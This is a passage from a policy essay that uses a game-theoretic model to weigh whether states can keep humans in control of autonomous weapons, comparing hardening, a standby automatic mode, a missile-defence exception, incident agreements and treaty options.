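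When a country hardens its forces, it reduces its rival's incentive to go first but not its own. Suppose the response lag is three years and only the United States hardens, which halves what China would gain by delegating alone. On balance, China would then lose about 2 points by going first, instead of gaining about 3. But the United States would still gain 3, because American shelters don't protect Chinese aircraft. China would expect the United States to delegate and would have to delegate in response. For restraint to last, both sides have to be hard to surprise, so each has an interest in the other's shelters as well as its own.

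Jamming an enemy's radio links puts pressure on it to remove its human operators, while shelters, decoys and spare bases do not. Weapons that shoot down drones can protect an attacker as well as a defender, and a country has less to fear from starting a war if its fleet can stop most of the retaliation.

### An automatic mode kept in reserve

A state can develop and test an automatic mode, train crews to supervise it, and still require human approval. This is already happening to some extent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that American forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of policy, although the weapons could act fully autonomously.

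If such preparations cut the lag from three years to six months, going first changes from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 7.6. A state then needs only a 16 per cent chance that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself. But the preparations deter the rival only if it knows about them, and it would see an army practising to fight without human approval.

Whether that does more harm than good depends on how much trust it destroys. Suppose both sides' preparations cut the lag from two years to one, which lowers the trust needed for restraint from 85 to 35 per cent. If each side was 90 per cent sure of the other beforehand and is 50 per cent sure afterwards, restraint has become safer. If the tests leave each side only 30 per cent sure, they have done more harm than good.

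A government could try to limit the damage by stating when it would remove humans from targeting decisions. American officials have come close to this. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior military leaders say the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A state in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as the others show it, would say this, but so would a state that had already decided to delegate and wanted to blame its competitors.

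A ready mode also lets the state that owns it move more quickly from restraint to delegation. A commander who is losing a battle can switch it on within minutes, and a government planning a surprise attack can switch it on everywhere at once. Horowitz and others see the difficulty of trusting untested weapons as a reason for caution, but that reason would be weaker because these weapons would have been tested.

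### An exception for missile defence

Few governments would sign a rule that forced a crew to wait for an officer while a missile was ten seconds away. An exception for such cases lets both sides automate where a human check is the greatest handicap, which removes the largest part of the advantage a state would gain by delegating alone. If close defence accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points of that advantage, only 1.5 points remain to be gained in other areas, and the threshold rises to 5.1 years. This assumes that automatic defences on both sides add nothing to the danger, which is roughly true of guns that hit only incoming missiles.

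It is hard to decide where the exception should end. One possible rule would allow automatic fire whenever too little time is left for a human check. This matches the reason for the exception, but it would allow automatic fire in more cases as missiles got faster. A state that bought faster missiles would push its rival to rely on the exception, and no inspector could establish afterwards how many seconds the crew had.

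Another rule would depend on the target. Machines could fire without human approval at incoming munitions within a few kilometres of whatever they protect, but never at the ship or truck that launched the munitions. This would remove some human checks even when there was time for them, but other governments could understand the rule and judge from the wreckage whether someone had broken it.

Exceptions also tend to spread. The 2012 American directive exempted the defence of bases and of crewed ships and vehicles. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where no crew's lives are at stake. An interceptor drone that flies 30 km to intercept an incoming drone is even harder to classify. It is defensive and targets only a machine, but it travels far enough to encounter something its owner did not expect.

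### Incident agreements and pauses

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement barred the two navies from mock attacks on each other's ships and had their officers meet every year to review close calls. Horowitz's proposal would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident would be less likely to escalate.

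In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It is unclear from the list whether the channel will cover military incidents. A telephone call cannot stop a clash between swarms that lasts ten seconds, but it might keep the two governments from fighting over it in the days that follow.

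An agreed pause would go further. If uncrewed forces clashed outside a war, both sides would cease fire for, say, ten minutes while officers talked, much as stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading. But no outside body would enforce the pause as an exchange enforces a trading halt, and a side that kept firing slightly longer than the other could win the fight. Keeping the forces apart is more promising because distance gives officers time to think. Radar can also measure distance, which makes a separation rule easier to verify than a limit on software.

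All these measures make mutual delegation less dangerous, which also weakens one of the reasons for restraint. Suppose they remove three quarters of the danger, so that *c* falls from 1 to 0.25. With a one-year lag, a state that went first would then gain 1.5 points instead of losing 5.2, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The agreements may still be worth having. If both sides end up delegating, each loses 2.5 points with the agreements and 10 without them. The agreements would therefore leave two governments 7.5 points better off if they were otherwise certain to delegate, but 2.5 points worse off if they were otherwise certain to keep restraint. The agreements are worth making if restraint would otherwise have had more than a 25 per cent chance of failing. After the Geneva conference, a lower estimate seems optimistic.

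Governments can also avoid the side effect by combining measures. If hardening halves *a* and *b* while incident agreements halve *c*, the threshold stays at 2.2 years, and mutual delegation becomes half as harmful. A hotline that halved the chance of any war would have the same effect, because it would halve all three quantities.

### A ban, limited rules or neither

Supporters of a ban think the Geneva talks have shown that consensus doesn't work. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" in a published statement to Løvold's readers. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, argued that armies are already using AI in targeting and that delay puts civilians at risk. Løvold concludes that serious states must look for rules elsewhere.

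States that could not get what they wanted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have written separate treaties before, against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly bind states that were not going to win a race for speed anyway. It could still make it harder for states outside it to delegate targeting decisions to machines, for example if an American ally that had signed refused to host autonomous weapons at its bases.

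A ban that included the major powers could be hard to verify, because removing human approval may take only a change of software. In an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, the treaty mainly has to give each side confidence that the other will comply, and imperfect inspection may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so the treaty would need inspections that could catch cheating and a penalty larger than the gain.

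Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. Missile defence at sea would fit within those limits. Horowitz puts more emphasis on confidence-building measures, and considers a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, a beginning. The declaration is not binding and China has not endorsed it. Limited rules like these require less of governments than a ban does, and so would leave most of the speed advantage available.

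Others think restraint is a mistake. Frank Kendall warned in 2016 that insisting on human control could put the United States at a disadvantage, and by 2026 he wanted commanders to let AI decide once it was better at deciding than people. His first argument, unlike his second, is that restraint is dangerous because the rival may not share it. That is true in both games, and it supports a short response lag as much as it supports delegation.

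The second argument is that if machines made fewer mistakes than people, mutual delegation could be better for both sides than mutual restraint, which would remove the dilemma. In the model, *c* would be negative, and each side would want the other to delegate. This is possible for some tasks, and software has improved quickly. But *c* also includes the danger that a war moves too fast for anyone to stop, which accurate targeting doesn't reduce. The machine would also have to stay accurate against an enemy trying to fool it. To check this, an army would need a record of its own mistakes to compare with the machine's, and according to Overton the British Ministry of Defence does not record civilian harm.
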